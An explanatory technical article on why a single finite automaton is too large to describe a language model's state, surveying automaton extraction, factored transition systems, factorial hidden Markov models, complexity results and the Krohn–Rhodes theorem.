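# Describing a language model's state as many small variables instead of one automaton

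## Why a single automaton for a language model is too large

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Computer scientists use automata to describe systems that read or produce sequences, such as text-search patterns and network protocols, because the system's whole behaviour then fits in a table that a person or a program can check. A large language model also reads and produces sequences, taking in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returning a probability for every possible next token. Researchers have therefore tried to explain or verify neural networks by writing down automata that behave the same way.

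A single automaton can often describe a small network trained on an artificial language, but an automaton for a model of natural language would be far too large. For any system that keeps track of several things at once, a single automaton needs a separate state for every combination of their values. This growth in the number of states is known as state explosion. One proposed alternative is to describe the state as many small variables, each with a few values and its own update rule, without listing the combinations.

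### When two histories share a state

A standard small example is the automaton that reads a binary number from left to right and accepts it if it is divisible by 3. Appending a digit d to a number x gives 2x + d, so the automaton only needs to keep the remainder when the number read so far is divided by 3. It has three states, one per remainder, and the table below lists its transitions.

| Remainder so far | Next digit is 0 | Next digit is 1 |
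|---|---|---|
| 0 (accept) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

The automaton needs exactly three states, one for each remainder on division by 3. The histories 10 (two) and 101 (five) can lead to the same state because both leave remainder 2, so whatever digits follow, either both results are divisible by 3 or neither is. The histories 1 and 10 must lead to different states because appending a 1 turns the first into 11 (three, accepted) and the second into 101 (five, rejected).

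In the 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this comparison into a general definition. Two histories are equivalent if no continuation separates them, and the classes of equivalent histories are the states of the smallest deterministic automaton for the language. A state is therefore the information about the past that affects what can follow. Some languages have infinitely many classes, so no finite automaton can describe them. Balanced brackets are the usual example, since the number of open brackets has no upper limit.

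A language model outputs probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting a string, so the definition of a state needs adjusting. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, put two histories in the same state if the model's next-token distributions are equivalent after every continuation. The analyst chooses what counts as equivalent. One option is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and require each token's probability to fall in the same interval under both distributions. A looser option only requires the same few tokens to rank highest. Equivalence can't mean "within some small distance of each other", because distribution A can be close to B and B close to C while A and C are far apart, which leaves no unique way to sort histories into states. Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large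 Language Models*, also make the classes depend on a chosen computation, so two inputs can be equivalent for one computation and distinct for another. They treat automata as a precedent for this idea but don't claim that language models are built as automata.

The words "every continuation" matter because a model can produce valid next moves without tracking the state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, whether or not anyone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random has no information about the state, but with 1,000 rows, its next move is valid in more than 99% of states.

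The same gap appears in trained models. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from Manhattan taxi rides. The models' predicted next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, but they did badly on tests of whether they treat two routes to the same intersection alike. The street map reconstructed from their outputs also contained streets with impossible orientations. So an automaton for a trained model has to describe the distinctions the model makes, which may be messier than the states of the world behind its training data.

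### Getting an automaton out of a trained network

Most work on extracting automata concerns recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which update one hidden vector after each symbol. That vector is the obvious place to look for a state. One family of methods partitions the space of hidden vectors, either by cutting each dimension into intervals or by clustering, then treats each region as a state and records which region follows which. Another family uses queries, as in Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm (1987), where a learner asks a "teacher" whether it accepts particular strings, proposes an automaton, and asks for a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the trained network as the teacher and a coarse partition of its hidden vectors to search for counterexamples. A third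 approach, used in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022), starts from a tree that stores sample strings and merges nodes whose labels agree and whose hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction.

Automaton extraction has succeeded mostly on small formal languages. Weiss and colleagues recovered correct automata for all seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark whose largest automata have five states, and so did Merrill and Tsilivis. Cutting every dimension of the network's state in two did much worse on the networks of Weiss and colleagues, often producing more than 60,000 states without finishing in 1,000 seconds. Their own method also struggled with a network that recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on its training and test sets. After three minutes, the best automaton it had extracted had 134 states and was close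 to random on the training data. L\* runs in time polynomial in the number of states, so it is still too slow when that number grows exponentially with some other quantity.

Natural language data is also sparse. *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that exact learning does not scale to natural language tasks, while clustering scales but loses precision. It estimates that about half of the 20,317 distinct words in one news dataset occur at most twice. An automaton must specify what each word does in each state, and the dataset has at most two examples of each of these rare words from which to learn this.

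### Transformers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Each part takes the vector at a position as input and adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts the residual stream at the last position into next-token probabilities. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular text are its activations, as opposed to its weights, which stay fixed after training.

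An RNN has a built-in transition function that computes the new hidden vector from the old one and the new symbol. A transformer has no such component. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, point out that it computes a state from the whole sequence, since attention lets every earlier symbol affect the result directly. An observer can compare the state before and after one more token, but has to infer the rule that connects them.

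Extraction is still possible. Adriaensen and Maene extracted automata from one-layer transformers with a residual stream only 16 numbers wide, using the activations just before the final conversion as the state space. For five small languages, they recovered the exact target automaton in all three training runs. When a transformer had not learned its language well enough to handle longer strings, the method tended to return a large automaton when time ran out. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) reports the same pattern with BERT, an early transformer that reads whole sentences and classifies them. BERT failed to learn one of the paper's sixteen languages, the divisible-by-3 language from the table above, and answered correctly only about 48% of the time. The extracted automaton had around 30 states instead of three and matched BERT's answers on only 69% of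 strings.

Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) came closest to building an automaton for a general-purpose language model in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*. They learned one from GPT-2, but only while a second automaton restricted what GPT-2 could write. In one case, it could write only "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in", followed by a field such as medicine or engineering. This is a sensible way to measure bias, but it keeps the automaton small by excluding nearly everything GPT-2 can do. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) instead builds compact automata from logs of the actions that language-model agents take, and uses them to predict failures and stop runs that are likely to fail. These automata summarise an agent's behaviour from step to step, but don't describe what the model inside the agent keeps track of.

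### How many states

A language model with a limited context window can be described exactly by a finite automaton. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) shows that any model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The states are the possible contexts. At each step the chain appends the token that the model emits and, once the window is full, drops the oldest token. Only the choice of token is random, and the current context and that token together determine the next context, so the chain is a deterministic automaton with probabilities attached to its transitions.

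A model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a context window of K tokens has V + V² + … + V^K states, which is roughly V^K when V is large. In Zekri and colleagues' toy model, V is 2 and K is 3, which gives 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, few enough to print the whole transition matrix. GPT-2 has V = 50,257 and K = 1,024, which gives about 10^4814 states. For GPT-3, whose window is twice as long, they put the number of non-zero transitions at about 10^9632, compared with about 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text.

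Even if we could store this automaton, it would explain nothing, because its states are just the texts themselves. Most of those texts are gibberish, and many of the rest differ in ways that make no difference to any continuation. Merging equivalent contexts, as Myhill and Nerode did, therefore reduces the number of states, perhaps enormously.

But there is a floor. Suppose that a model keeps track of n yes/no facts, that every combination of answers can occur, and that for each fact some continuation makes the answer matter. Take any two histories that disagree on at least one fact. The continuation that brings up that fact separates them, so they belong to different states, and the automaton needs at least 2^n of them. The fifth Tomita language, strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, is the smallest interesting case, with two facts and four states. A story with thirty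 characters, any of whom may be alive or dead, needs 2^30, or more than a billion, before anyone has a location. Three hundred such facts need about 10^90. (The figure for GPT-2's contexts is itself roughly 2 to the power of 16,000, so merging saves a lot only if the model tracks far fewer than 16,000 independent facts.)

The variables can have more than two values. In the Connect-4 variant with 1,000 rows, each of the seven columns holds between 0 and 1,000 discs. Seven counters describe this game completely, while a single automaton needs about 10^21 states, one for each combination of counts.

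GPT-2 does not store a row for each of its states, since even its largest version has only about 1.5 billion weights. The network is already a compact description of the enormous automaton, but a person cannot read it. This gives some reason to hope that a compact and readable description exists, but does not guarantee it.

### The argument for many small variables

Weiss and colleagues noted that extraction techniques at the time treated all of a network's dimensions as a single state. The argument for abandoning this approach has five premises.

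1. A language model keeps track of many things at once.
2. If those things change largely separately, small machines running side by side on the same input describe the same behaviour, at a size that adds instead of multiplying.
3. Features in the model's activations (properties that the model represents, usually as directions in the residual stream) can serve as the variables of those machines.
4. These variables are independent enough for the saving in premise 2 to survive.
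5. Each variable has an update rule that somebody can state: given its current value, the next token and perhaps a few other variables, what its next value will be.

If all five hold, one can describe a language model's state by a list of variables with an update rule for each, without listing the joint states. Computer scientists call this a factored transition system. For 300 yes/no facts that change separately, it consists of 300 two-state machines, with 600 states in total instead of 10^90.

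The first premise is hard to doubt in general, although the taxi models show that a network may not track the things its designers would list. The second is mathematical, and most of the difficulty comes from the word "largely". The other three are claims about trained networks, and each can fail while the others hold. For example, a feature might register only the current word and affect nothing later, so it would not be part of the state in Myhill and Nerode's sense. If only premise 5 fails, we can still read the model's state at a given moment, but we can't explain how it changes. A failure of premise 4 would be more damaging, because the rule for one variable would have to mention many others. A table for such a rule needs a row for every combination of their values, so the tables would grow exponentially with the number of variables mentioned.

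## Describing a system as several small machines running together

The second premise, that small machines running side by side can replace one large one, rests on a construction called the product automaton. Take two automata that read the same symbols. The first has a set of states Q₁ and an update rule δ₁, which gives the next state for each state and symbol. The second has Q₂ and δ₂. Their synchronous product has one state for every pair in Q₁ × Q₂, and every symbol a updates both members of the pair:

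δ((q₁, q₂), a) = (δ₁(q₁, a), δ₂(q₂, a))

The product starts in the pair of starting states. To make it accept exactly the strings that both machines accept, we mark a pair as accepting if both of its states are accepting. The four-state automaton for the fifth Tomita language is a product of this kind. One two-state machine changes state at every a, the other at every b, and a string belongs to the language if it has an even number of a's and an even number of b's.

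The product has |Q₁| × |Q₂| states, and each further machine multiplies that number by its own number of states. We can follow a string without building the product, because we only need each machine's current state and transition table.

### Five variables and 4,000 joint states

Consider a program that reads a text token by token and keeps track of five things.

| Variable | Possible values | How many |
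|---|---|---|
| Quotation | open, closed | 2 |
| Bracket depth | 0, 1, 2, 3 or more | 4 |
| Language | one of five | 5 |
| Number of the current subject | singular, plural | 2 |
| Topic | one of fifty | 50 |

A joint state is one choice from each row, so there are 2 × 4 × 5 × 2 × 50 = 4,000 joint states. A single automaton needs a separate state for each of them, while five separate machines have only 2 + 4 + 5 + 2 + 50 = 63 values in total. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, the single automaton's table has 200 million entries, one for each pair of state and token. The five smaller tables have 3.15 million entries in total, less than 2% as many.

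Most of the 200 million entries repeat one another. Suppose the text so far is "The chefs (who trained in Lyon", so that the joint state is closed, depth 1, English, plural, cooking. A closing bracket takes the depth from 1 to 0 and changes nothing else, whatever the language, number and topic are. The bracket machine needs one entry for this, while the single automaton needs one for each of the 1,000 joint states with depth 1. If we add a sixth variable with ten values, the single automaton grows to 40,000 states and the list of values to 73.

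### When a system counts as factored

Verification and planning have long dealt with systems too large to list state by state. Verification checks that a circuit, protocol or program cannot reach a bad state, and planning looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. *Planning and Optimization E9. Merge-and-Shrink* (Helmert and Röger, 2024) defines a factored transition system as a set of small transition systems with the same labels, which together represent their product. A label is whatever triggers a change, such as an action in planning or a token in the text tracker.

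The running example has one package and two trucks. The package is on the left, on the right, in truck A or in truck B, and each truck is on the left or the right. This gives three factors with eight values in total, which combine into 16 joint states. In the package's factor, the action "pick up the package on the left with truck A" moves the package from the left into truck A. The same action changes nothing in truck A's factor, but it can only occur there when the truck is on the left. The product of the factors allows an action only where every factor allows it, so the package can't be loaded into truck A when the truck is on the right, even though the package's factor contains nothing about where the trucks are.

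This kind of blocking can't occur in the text tracker, because any token can follow any text. If two of its variables interact, the update rules must include that interaction.

*Merge-and-Shrink Abstraction* (Helmert, Haslum and colleagues, 2014) gives an exact test for whether a system's transitions are factored. For any two transitions with the same label, a new starting state can be made by taking the values of some variables from the first transition's starting state and the rest from the second's. The label must lead from this new state to the same mixture of the two end states. This is equivalent to requiring that a label's effect on a variable dep
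 only on that variable's own value.

The tracker passes this test while its variables are separate. But it fails if brackets inside a quotation don't count. An opening bracket then takes "closed, depth 0" to "closed, depth 1", and leaves "open, depth 2" unchanged. Combining "open" from the second starting state with "depth 0" from the first gives "open, depth 0". To pass the test, the tracker would have to move from there to "open, depth 1" when it reads the bracket, but it stays at depth 0.

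### The cost of coupling

The simplest fix is to let the rule for bracket depth depend on the quotation variable as well. The depth table then has 4 × 2 = 8 rows instead of 4, one for each combination of the two values, and the total rises from 63 rows to 67. This is a looser kind of factored transition system, in which each variable has its own update rule but that rule may depend on other variables. The argument about language models relies on the looser kind, because nobody expects everything in a text to change independently.

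The table below repeats the count for other patterns of dependence.

| How the tracker's variables depend on each other | Rows in all tables | Entries with 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate variables | 63 | 3.15 million |
| Depth depends on quotation | 67 | 3.35 million |
| The same, and the other four variables all depend on topic | 900 | 45 million |
| Every variable depends on every other | 20,000 | 1 billion |
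| One automaton, for comparison | 4,000 | 200 million |

If every variable depends on every other, each of the five tables has 4,000 rows, and together they have five times as many entries as the single automaton's table. Each entry is smaller, because it holds the value of one variable rather than a whole joint state, but the five tables still need 13 bits for each joint state and token, against 12 for the automaton. Splitting the state into variables makes the tables smaller in total only when each variable depends on few others, preferably ones with few values. Depending on the topic makes a variable's table 50 times larger, while depending on quotation only doubles it.

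We can use the same arithmetic to quantify "largely" in the second premise. If each of the 300 yes/no facts depends on k others, their tables have 300 × 2^(k+1) rows in total. That is 600 rows when the facts are separate (k = 0), 4,800 at k = 3, about 600,000 at k = 10 and more than 600 million at k = 20.

Coupling can also be handled by merging variables or splitting labels, but both methods can fail to keep the description small when many variables interact. Merging quotation and depth gives a single variable with eight values, which brings the tracker to 65 rows and makes it pass the strict test again. But as Helmert and colleagues point out, any system with only one variable is trivially factored, and merging everything that interacts can leave just one variable. Splitting labels makes "opening bracket inside a quotation" and "opening bracket outside a quotation" different labels, each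 possible in only one state of the quotation machine. If every variable depends on every other, each token may need 4,000 versions, which would replace the 200 million entries with 200 million labels.

### The factorial hidden Markov model

In the text tracker, the next token determines each variable's new value. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a similar but probabilistic model, in which the state changes at random and an observer sees only an output that depends on the state. In speech recognition, for example, the outputs are sounds and the hidden states are phonemes. An ordinary HMM has one hidden variable, so it needs 2^30 hidden states to carry 30 bits of information about the past.

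Ghahramani and Jordan (1997), in *Factorial Hidden Markov Models*, replaced the single hidden variable with M variables of K values each. In the basic version, each variable changes according to its own K × K table of probabilities, and the probability of a joint transition is the product of the separate ones:

P(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁) = P(Sₜ⁽¹⁾ | Sₜ₋₁⁽¹⁾) × … × P(Sₜ⁽ᴹ⁾ | Sₜ₋₁⁽ᴹ⁾)

Thirty two-valued variables can then carry the 30 bits. Ng, Chilinski and Silva (2016), in *Scaling Factorial Hidden Markov Models*, compare the 2M transition parameters needed for M two-valued variables with the 2^M × (2^M − 1) needed for an ordinary HMM with the same joint states. For M = 30, the counts are 60 and about 10^18. Coupling the variables removes this saving, just as it does for automata. Ghahramani and Jordan note that if all M variables, with K values each, may interact freely, the model is equivalent to an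 ordinary HMM with K^M states.

Small transition tables are also not enough to keep the description compact, because the output depends on the state too. If the output is one of D symbols, a full table of output probabilities has D × K^M entries. For the text tracker, listing the next-token probabilities for each joint state takes 4,000 × 50,000 = 200 million numbers, the same number as the single automaton needs.

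A common solution is to give each value of each variable a score for every token, add up the scores of the current values, and convert the totals into probabilities. The tracker then needs 63 × 50,000 = 3.15 million scores, but each variable can affect the prediction only by adding to the tokens' totals. Nepal and Yates (2013), in *Factorial Hidden Markov Models for Learning Representations of Natural Language*, trained a model of this kind on about 113,000 sentences of newspaper and biomedical text. When they used its hidden variables as features for labelling parts of speech, the error on words missing from the labelled training data was 4% lower than with features from ordinary HMMs.

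Scores can also replace the large tables that coupling creates. Ghahramani and Jordan suggest scoring interactions between pairs of variables, though this makes the model harder to train. With 300 yes/no variables, there are about 45,000 pairs, while a table covering every combination of values has 2^300 rows. So even when many variables depend on one another, the system can still have a short description if its update rules have a simple form.

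Inferring the hidden state from the outputs is harder than writing the model down. The variables change independently, but each output usually depends on all of them, so observing the output makes them dependent. If a microphone picks up speech in a room with two people, learning that one of them was silent makes it more likely that the other was talking. Exact inference therefore requires a probability for every joint state rather than separate probabilities for each variable.

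For M variables with K values each, Ghahramani and Jordan's exact algorithm takes on the order of T × M × K^(M+1) steps to process T outputs, compared with T × K^(2M) for converting the model to an ordinary HMM and using the standard algorithm. With 30 two-valued variables, their algorithm still needs roughly 64 billion steps per output. In *Tensorized algorithms and scalable filtering methods*, Barrios and Sgouralis (2026) speed up the calculation by working on a multidimensional array with one dimension per variable, without building the large HMM, but the array still has an entry for every joint state.

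Approximate inference takes much less computation. Ghahramani and Jordan treated the variables as M separate chains and adjusted each one to compensate for the others, which takes computation proportional to T × M × K². On artificial data, this did about as well as exact inference. Taylor and Hinton (2012), in *Products of Hidden Markov Models*, studied a different model whose chains stay independent once the outputs are known, so inference can run in each chain separately. Calculating the probability of a sequence is still difficult in this model because it involves a sum over all possible sequences of the same length, and they had to estimate it by sampling.

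Factored models also need less data. In one of Ghahramani and Jordan's tests, with five three-valued variables and 20 short training sequences, an ordinary HMM with 243 states fitted the training data better than the process that had generated it. On new data, it needed about 175 more bits per observation than that process, while the factored models needed about 4 to 5 more. On the melodies of Bach chorales, ordinary HMMs overfitted beyond about 40 states. Factored models with up to 1,000 joint states showed no sign of overfitting and predicted unseen melodies better. But Ghahramani and Jordan acknowledged that neither kind of model was easy to interpret musically. Factors learned from a language model's state could likewise predict well and still be hard to interpret.

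### Short descriptions and hard questions

In a deterministic tracker, the text determines the value of every variable, so the inference problem does not arise. Following a text takes five table lookups per token. If the bracket machine is separate from the others, we can check whether depth 3 is reachable by looking at its four states. Questions about combinations of values can be much harder to answer.

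The standard example is the problem of deciding whether some string is accepted by all of several automata. Suppose six machines read the same string of identical symbols, and each counts its length modulo one of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Each accepts when its count is one less than its modulus. The machines have 41 states in total, but the shortest string that all six accept is 30,029 symbols long, because their product has 30,030 states and passes through all the others before reaching the one where all six accept.

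Arithmetic gives the answer immediately for these machines, but no such shortcut is known for automata in general. In 1977 Dexter Kozen proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A search doesn't need to store the product, because it can compute each next joint state from the small tables, but it may have to go through exponentially many joint states.

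Deciding whether a system can reach a given state follows the same pattern. It takes polynomial time if the input lists every state and transition, but is PSPACE-hard if the input is a compact description. Part of this jump occurs because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, and the compact description of the same system is exponentially shorter.

In the worst case, analyzing a system once and storing a short summary does not make later questions about it easy. Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf (2010) show this in *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking*. They prove that checking properties of a system made of several components, which may share variables, stays PSPACE-hard even after preprocessing if the stored result has polynomial size. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that binary decision diagrams,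 which verification tools use to store large sets of states compactly, sometimes have to grow faster than any polynomial.

A computer can search the tracker's 4,000 joint states instantly. But for a language model with hundreds of variables, we might be unable to find out whether some dangerous combination of values can ever occur, even with a complete and correct list of the variables and their update rules.

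### Abstraction and compositional checking

Verification and planning tools often avoid the worst case by discarding detail. The simplest method is projection, which keeps some variables and drops the rest. If we project the coupled tracker onto bracket depth alone, four states remain, but an opening bracket has two possible effects because we have dropped the quotation variable that determined which one occurs. The projection allows everything the full tracker can do, plus some things it can't. Any state that is unreachable in the projection is therefore unreachable in the full tracker, but a path in the projection may not exist in the full tracker.

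Projecting onto depth and quotation together leaves eight states and adds no behaviour that the full system lacks, because neither variable depends on anything outside the pair. Sparse dependence keeps the tables short, and it also lets us answer questions about a few variables exactly without tracking the others.

If the variables depend more on each other, a projection can give a very poor estimate. In an example from Helmert and colleagues, one truck has to deliver two packages, and the shortest plan takes six steps. Projecting onto one package gives an estimate of two steps, and projecting onto that package and the truck gives four. As the number of packages grows, any projection of manageable size leaves out nearly all of them, so the error grows without limit.

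The merge-and-shrink method keeps some information about every variable instead of complete information about a few. It replaces two factors with their product, shrinks that product by treating some of its states as one, and repeats until a single factor remains. The result is exact if every shrinking step combines only states with the same future behaviour. This exact version is essentially Myhill and Nerode's merging of equivalent histories, done piece by piece without building the full product. Sabnani and colleagues proposed it for communicating automata in 1989. *Compositional minimisation of finite state systems using interface specifications* (Graf, Steffen and Lüttgen, 2015) refines the approach by using constraints on how the components communicate to reduce them further along the way.

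How well this works depends on the system. The smallest exactly equivalent system is often too large to build, and shrinking then has to lose information. Helmert and colleagues tried their exact version on six planning benchmarks solvable in polynomial time, and it computed perfect distances to the goal in polynomial time on three of them. In *Merge-and-Shrink*, Sievers and Helmert work out when each kind of step keeps all the real behaviour, when it adds false states or transitions, and when a path in the reduced system can be turned back into a path in the original. In *A Theory of Merge-and-Shrink for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Klößner, Torralba and colleagues (2023) extend the theory to actions with random outcomes, which brings it somewhat closer to language models.

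All these methods start from a description of the system's components or variables. Engineers usually have such a description because they designed the circuit or wrote the planning problem themselves, but a trained network doesn't come with one.

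## When one automaton can be split into smaller ones

If we don't have a list of variables, we can search for them in the automaton's transition table. A candidate variable is a way of grouping the states. It passes the test if any two states in the same group, given the same input, move to states that also share a group, though it may be a different one.

### Groupings that every input respects

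A counter with six states, numbered 0 to 5, moves up by one at each tick and goes from 5 back to 0. If we group the states into even and odd, a tick takes every even state to an odd one and every odd state to an even one, so the current group is enough to predict the next. This grouping is a congruence, which is a division of the states into blocks such that, for every input, all the states in a block move into the same block. Zimmermann (2020), in *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*, calls this an "admissible partition". The blocks are the states of a smaller automaton, here a counter modulo 2.

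Grouping the states by their remainder on division by 3 gives a second congruence, whose blocks form a counter modulo 3.

| State | Remainder modulo 2 | Remainder modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |

No two states agree in both columns, so the two remainders together identify the state. A two-state counter and a three-state counter running side by side can therefore replace the six-state counter.

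To find congruences, we can put two states in the same block and work out which other states must then share a block. If 0 and 2 share a block, then 1 and 3 must too, because a tick takes 0 to 1 and 2 to 3. The same then holds for 2 and 4, and so on, which groups the states into even and odd. Starting with 0 and 3 groups them by remainder modulo 3. Starting with 0 and 1 forces all six states into one block, so knowing the block gives no information about the state.

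In a counter modulo a prime, such as 7, every starting pair ends that way. If two states that are d apart share a block, so do any two states that are d apart, and steps of size d visit every state before returning to the start. The counter therefore has only the two trivial congruences, with all states together or each state alone, so no smaller machine can track part of its state without information about the rest.

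A counter modulo 4 is an intermediate case. Even and odd still form a congruence, but no second congruence separates 0 from 2. A second two-state machine can separate them if it also receives the state of the first. In binary, the last digit of the count flips at every tick, and the other digit flips only when the last digit goes from 1 to 0. This arrangement is a cascade, in which each machine receives the input and the states of the machines before it.

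Zimmermann proves that any congruence on an automaton's states gives a cascade of two machines. The first tracks which block the current state is in, and the second needs only as many states as the largest block has. If grouping the original states by the second machine's state also gives a congruence, the second machine doesn't need the first machine's state, and the two can run independently.

In the 4,000-state text tracker, grouping states by bracket depth is a congruence only if brackets inside quotations count like any others. If they don't, grouping by quotation status is still a congruence, so the quotation machine can come first in a cascade, with the depth machine after it.

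The tracker has about 8 million pairs of states, and a computer can easily try them all. An automaton that tracks 300 yes/no facts has about 10^180 pairs, so the search for small variables suffers from the same state explosion that the variables are supposed to avoid.

### Prime and composite automata

A congruence describes how an automaton's states change, but we can also consider only which strings the automaton accepts. An automaton is composite if it accepts exactly the strings that several other automata all accept, where each of these has fewer states than the smallest automaton for the language. Otherwise it is prime. The six-state counter that accepts multiples of 6 is composite, because a number is a multiple of 6 exactly when it is a multiple of both 2 and 3.

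The counter that accepts multiples of 4 is prime, even though a cascade of two two-state machines can replace it. Any automaton with three states or fewer that accepts every multiple of 4 also accepts 6, so no intersection of such automata can reject 6. The cascade works because its second machine takes the first machine's state as input, whereas the automata in an intersection run independently.

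Orna Kupferman and Jonathan Mosheiff introduced these definitions in 2015, but their lower and upper bounds on the difficulty of testing for primality were far apart. They showed that it is at least as hard as checking whether a path connects two points in a graph, which is easy, and that it is in ExpSpace, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input.

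*Deciding DFA-Primality is NP-Hard* (Spenner, 2026) raised the lower bound to NP-hard, so a polynomial-time test for primality would imply that P = NP. The proof turns any logical formula into an automaton that is prime exactly when some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. The automaton reads such a choice as a string of 0s and 1s and uses repetitions of the string to check the formula's clauses one at a time. The upper bound is still ExpSpace, so the problem could be much harder than NP.

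Some restricted cases are easier. In *Decomposing Finite Languages*, Spenner (2023) completely described the prime automata among those that accept only finitely many strings, and showed that testing for them is no harder than the graph problem. But splitting a composite automaton may be of little practical use. One construction uses an automaton that rejects all strings above a certain length, plus a separate automaton for each remaining string that must be rejected. With two symbols and a maximum length of 20, there could be up to about two million of these separate automata. In the 2026 proof, the smaller automata usually have only one state fewer than the original, and Spenner notes that practical applications may need much smaller components.

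### What the Krohn–Rhodes theorem guarantees

Cascades are more powerful than separate machines. In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of permutation and reset machines can simulate any finite automaton. In a permutation machine, every input rearranges the states without merging any of them, as a tick does in a counter. In a reset machine, every input either leaves the state alone or sends all states to the same one, as when a memory cell keeps its value until something overwrites it.

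In the text tracker, a quotation variable that flips at every quotation mark is a permutation machine. A language variable that keeps its value until a word from another language appears is a reset machine. The bracket machine is neither, because an opening bracket sends both depth 2 and "3 or more" to "3 or more" but doesn't send all four states to the same place. The theorem guarantees that we can break this machine down further.

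The theorem doesn't guarantee that the cascade is smaller than the automaton, so it isn't strong support for describing a language model by many small variables. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that allows up to 2^|Q| components for an automaton with |Q| states. Each component can have up to |Q| states, and the components form at most |Q| levels. For the six-state counter, the limit is 64 components, although two are enough. For the 4,000-state tracker, the limit is about 10^1204.

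Zimmermann gives another construction that needs at most |Q| − 1 permutation-reset machines, in which each input either permutes the states or sends them all to the same state. The machines find the automaton's state by elimination, and the first records one state it cannot be in. In a five-state example, one input never leads to state 1, so after that input the machine records "not 1". If the other input then moves every state up by one, the record changes to "not 2". The next machine rules out one of the four remaining states, and so on until only one is left.

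The machines in this example have 5, 4, 3 and 2 states, so they have 120 joint states, while the automaton they describe has only five. For the text tracker, the construction could use 3,999 machines, the first of which would have as many states as the tracker. The variables would also be hard to interpret, since a variable such as "the tracker is not in state 2,718" is no more useful to a person than the original list of states.

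A better construction can't fix this in general. As Liu and colleagues note, there are |Q|^(|Q| × |Σ|) different transition tables for |Q| states and |Σ| input symbols. With 4,000 states and 50,000 tokens, specifying one takes about 2.4 billion bits. Only a tiny fraction of the tables can have short descriptions, because there are far fewer short descriptions than tables. Factoring makes an automaton much smaller only if the automaton has special structure. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem holds with or without that structure, so it gives no evidence that a language model's state consists of small variables.

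### How transformers avoid going step by step

The theorem has been more useful for explaining how a transformer could simulate an automaton at all. An automaton processes a text of T symbols in T sequential steps, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than T. Liu and colleagues call a network a "shortcut" if it gets the same answer as the automaton with a depth that grows more slowly than T.

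"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite automaton has a shortcut with depth proportional to the logarithm of T, the length of the text. Each input symbol defines a function that gives the next state for every current state. One layer can combine the functions of neighbouring symbols into functions for pairs, the next can combine those into functions for groups of four, and each later layer can double the length again. After about ten layers, the network has a function for a text of 1,024 symbols and can apply it to the starting state. The intermediate activations in this construction describe what a stretch of text would do to any state, so they needn't contain the automaton's actual state at each step.

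For many automata, the transformer's depth doesn't have to grow with the length of the text. Liu and colleagues use the Krohn–Rhodes cascade for these. One attention layer can simulate a modular counter by adding up all the inputs, and the feed-forward part then takes the remainder. Another can simulate a memory cell by attending to the most recent symbol that changed it. The residual stream passes the results to later components of the cascade.

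This works for all automata that are "solvable", a condition on the permutation machines in the cascade. The condition fails, for example, if the inputs can put five objects into every possible order. A constant-depth transformer of reasonable width can't simulate such automata on long inputs unless two classes of parallel computation, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

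The constant-depth construction needs few layers, but their width can grow doubly exponentially with the number of states. Some automata allow much better constructions. One example is a walker on a line of n positions who stays in place when a step would go past either end, much like the tracker's bracket depth. Two layers are enough for this automaton, however long the line or the text, because attention can find the last time the walker reached an end.

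To find out whether training produces shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every finite automaton, including non-solvable ones. More complicated automata needed deeper networks, and training was unstable, with accuracy sometimes rising and then falling. In networks trained on the line-walking task, some attention heads picked out the last visit to each end, as in the two-layer construction. But the researchers could interpret only a few simple models, and they don't claim that the trained networks follow the constructions in their proofs.

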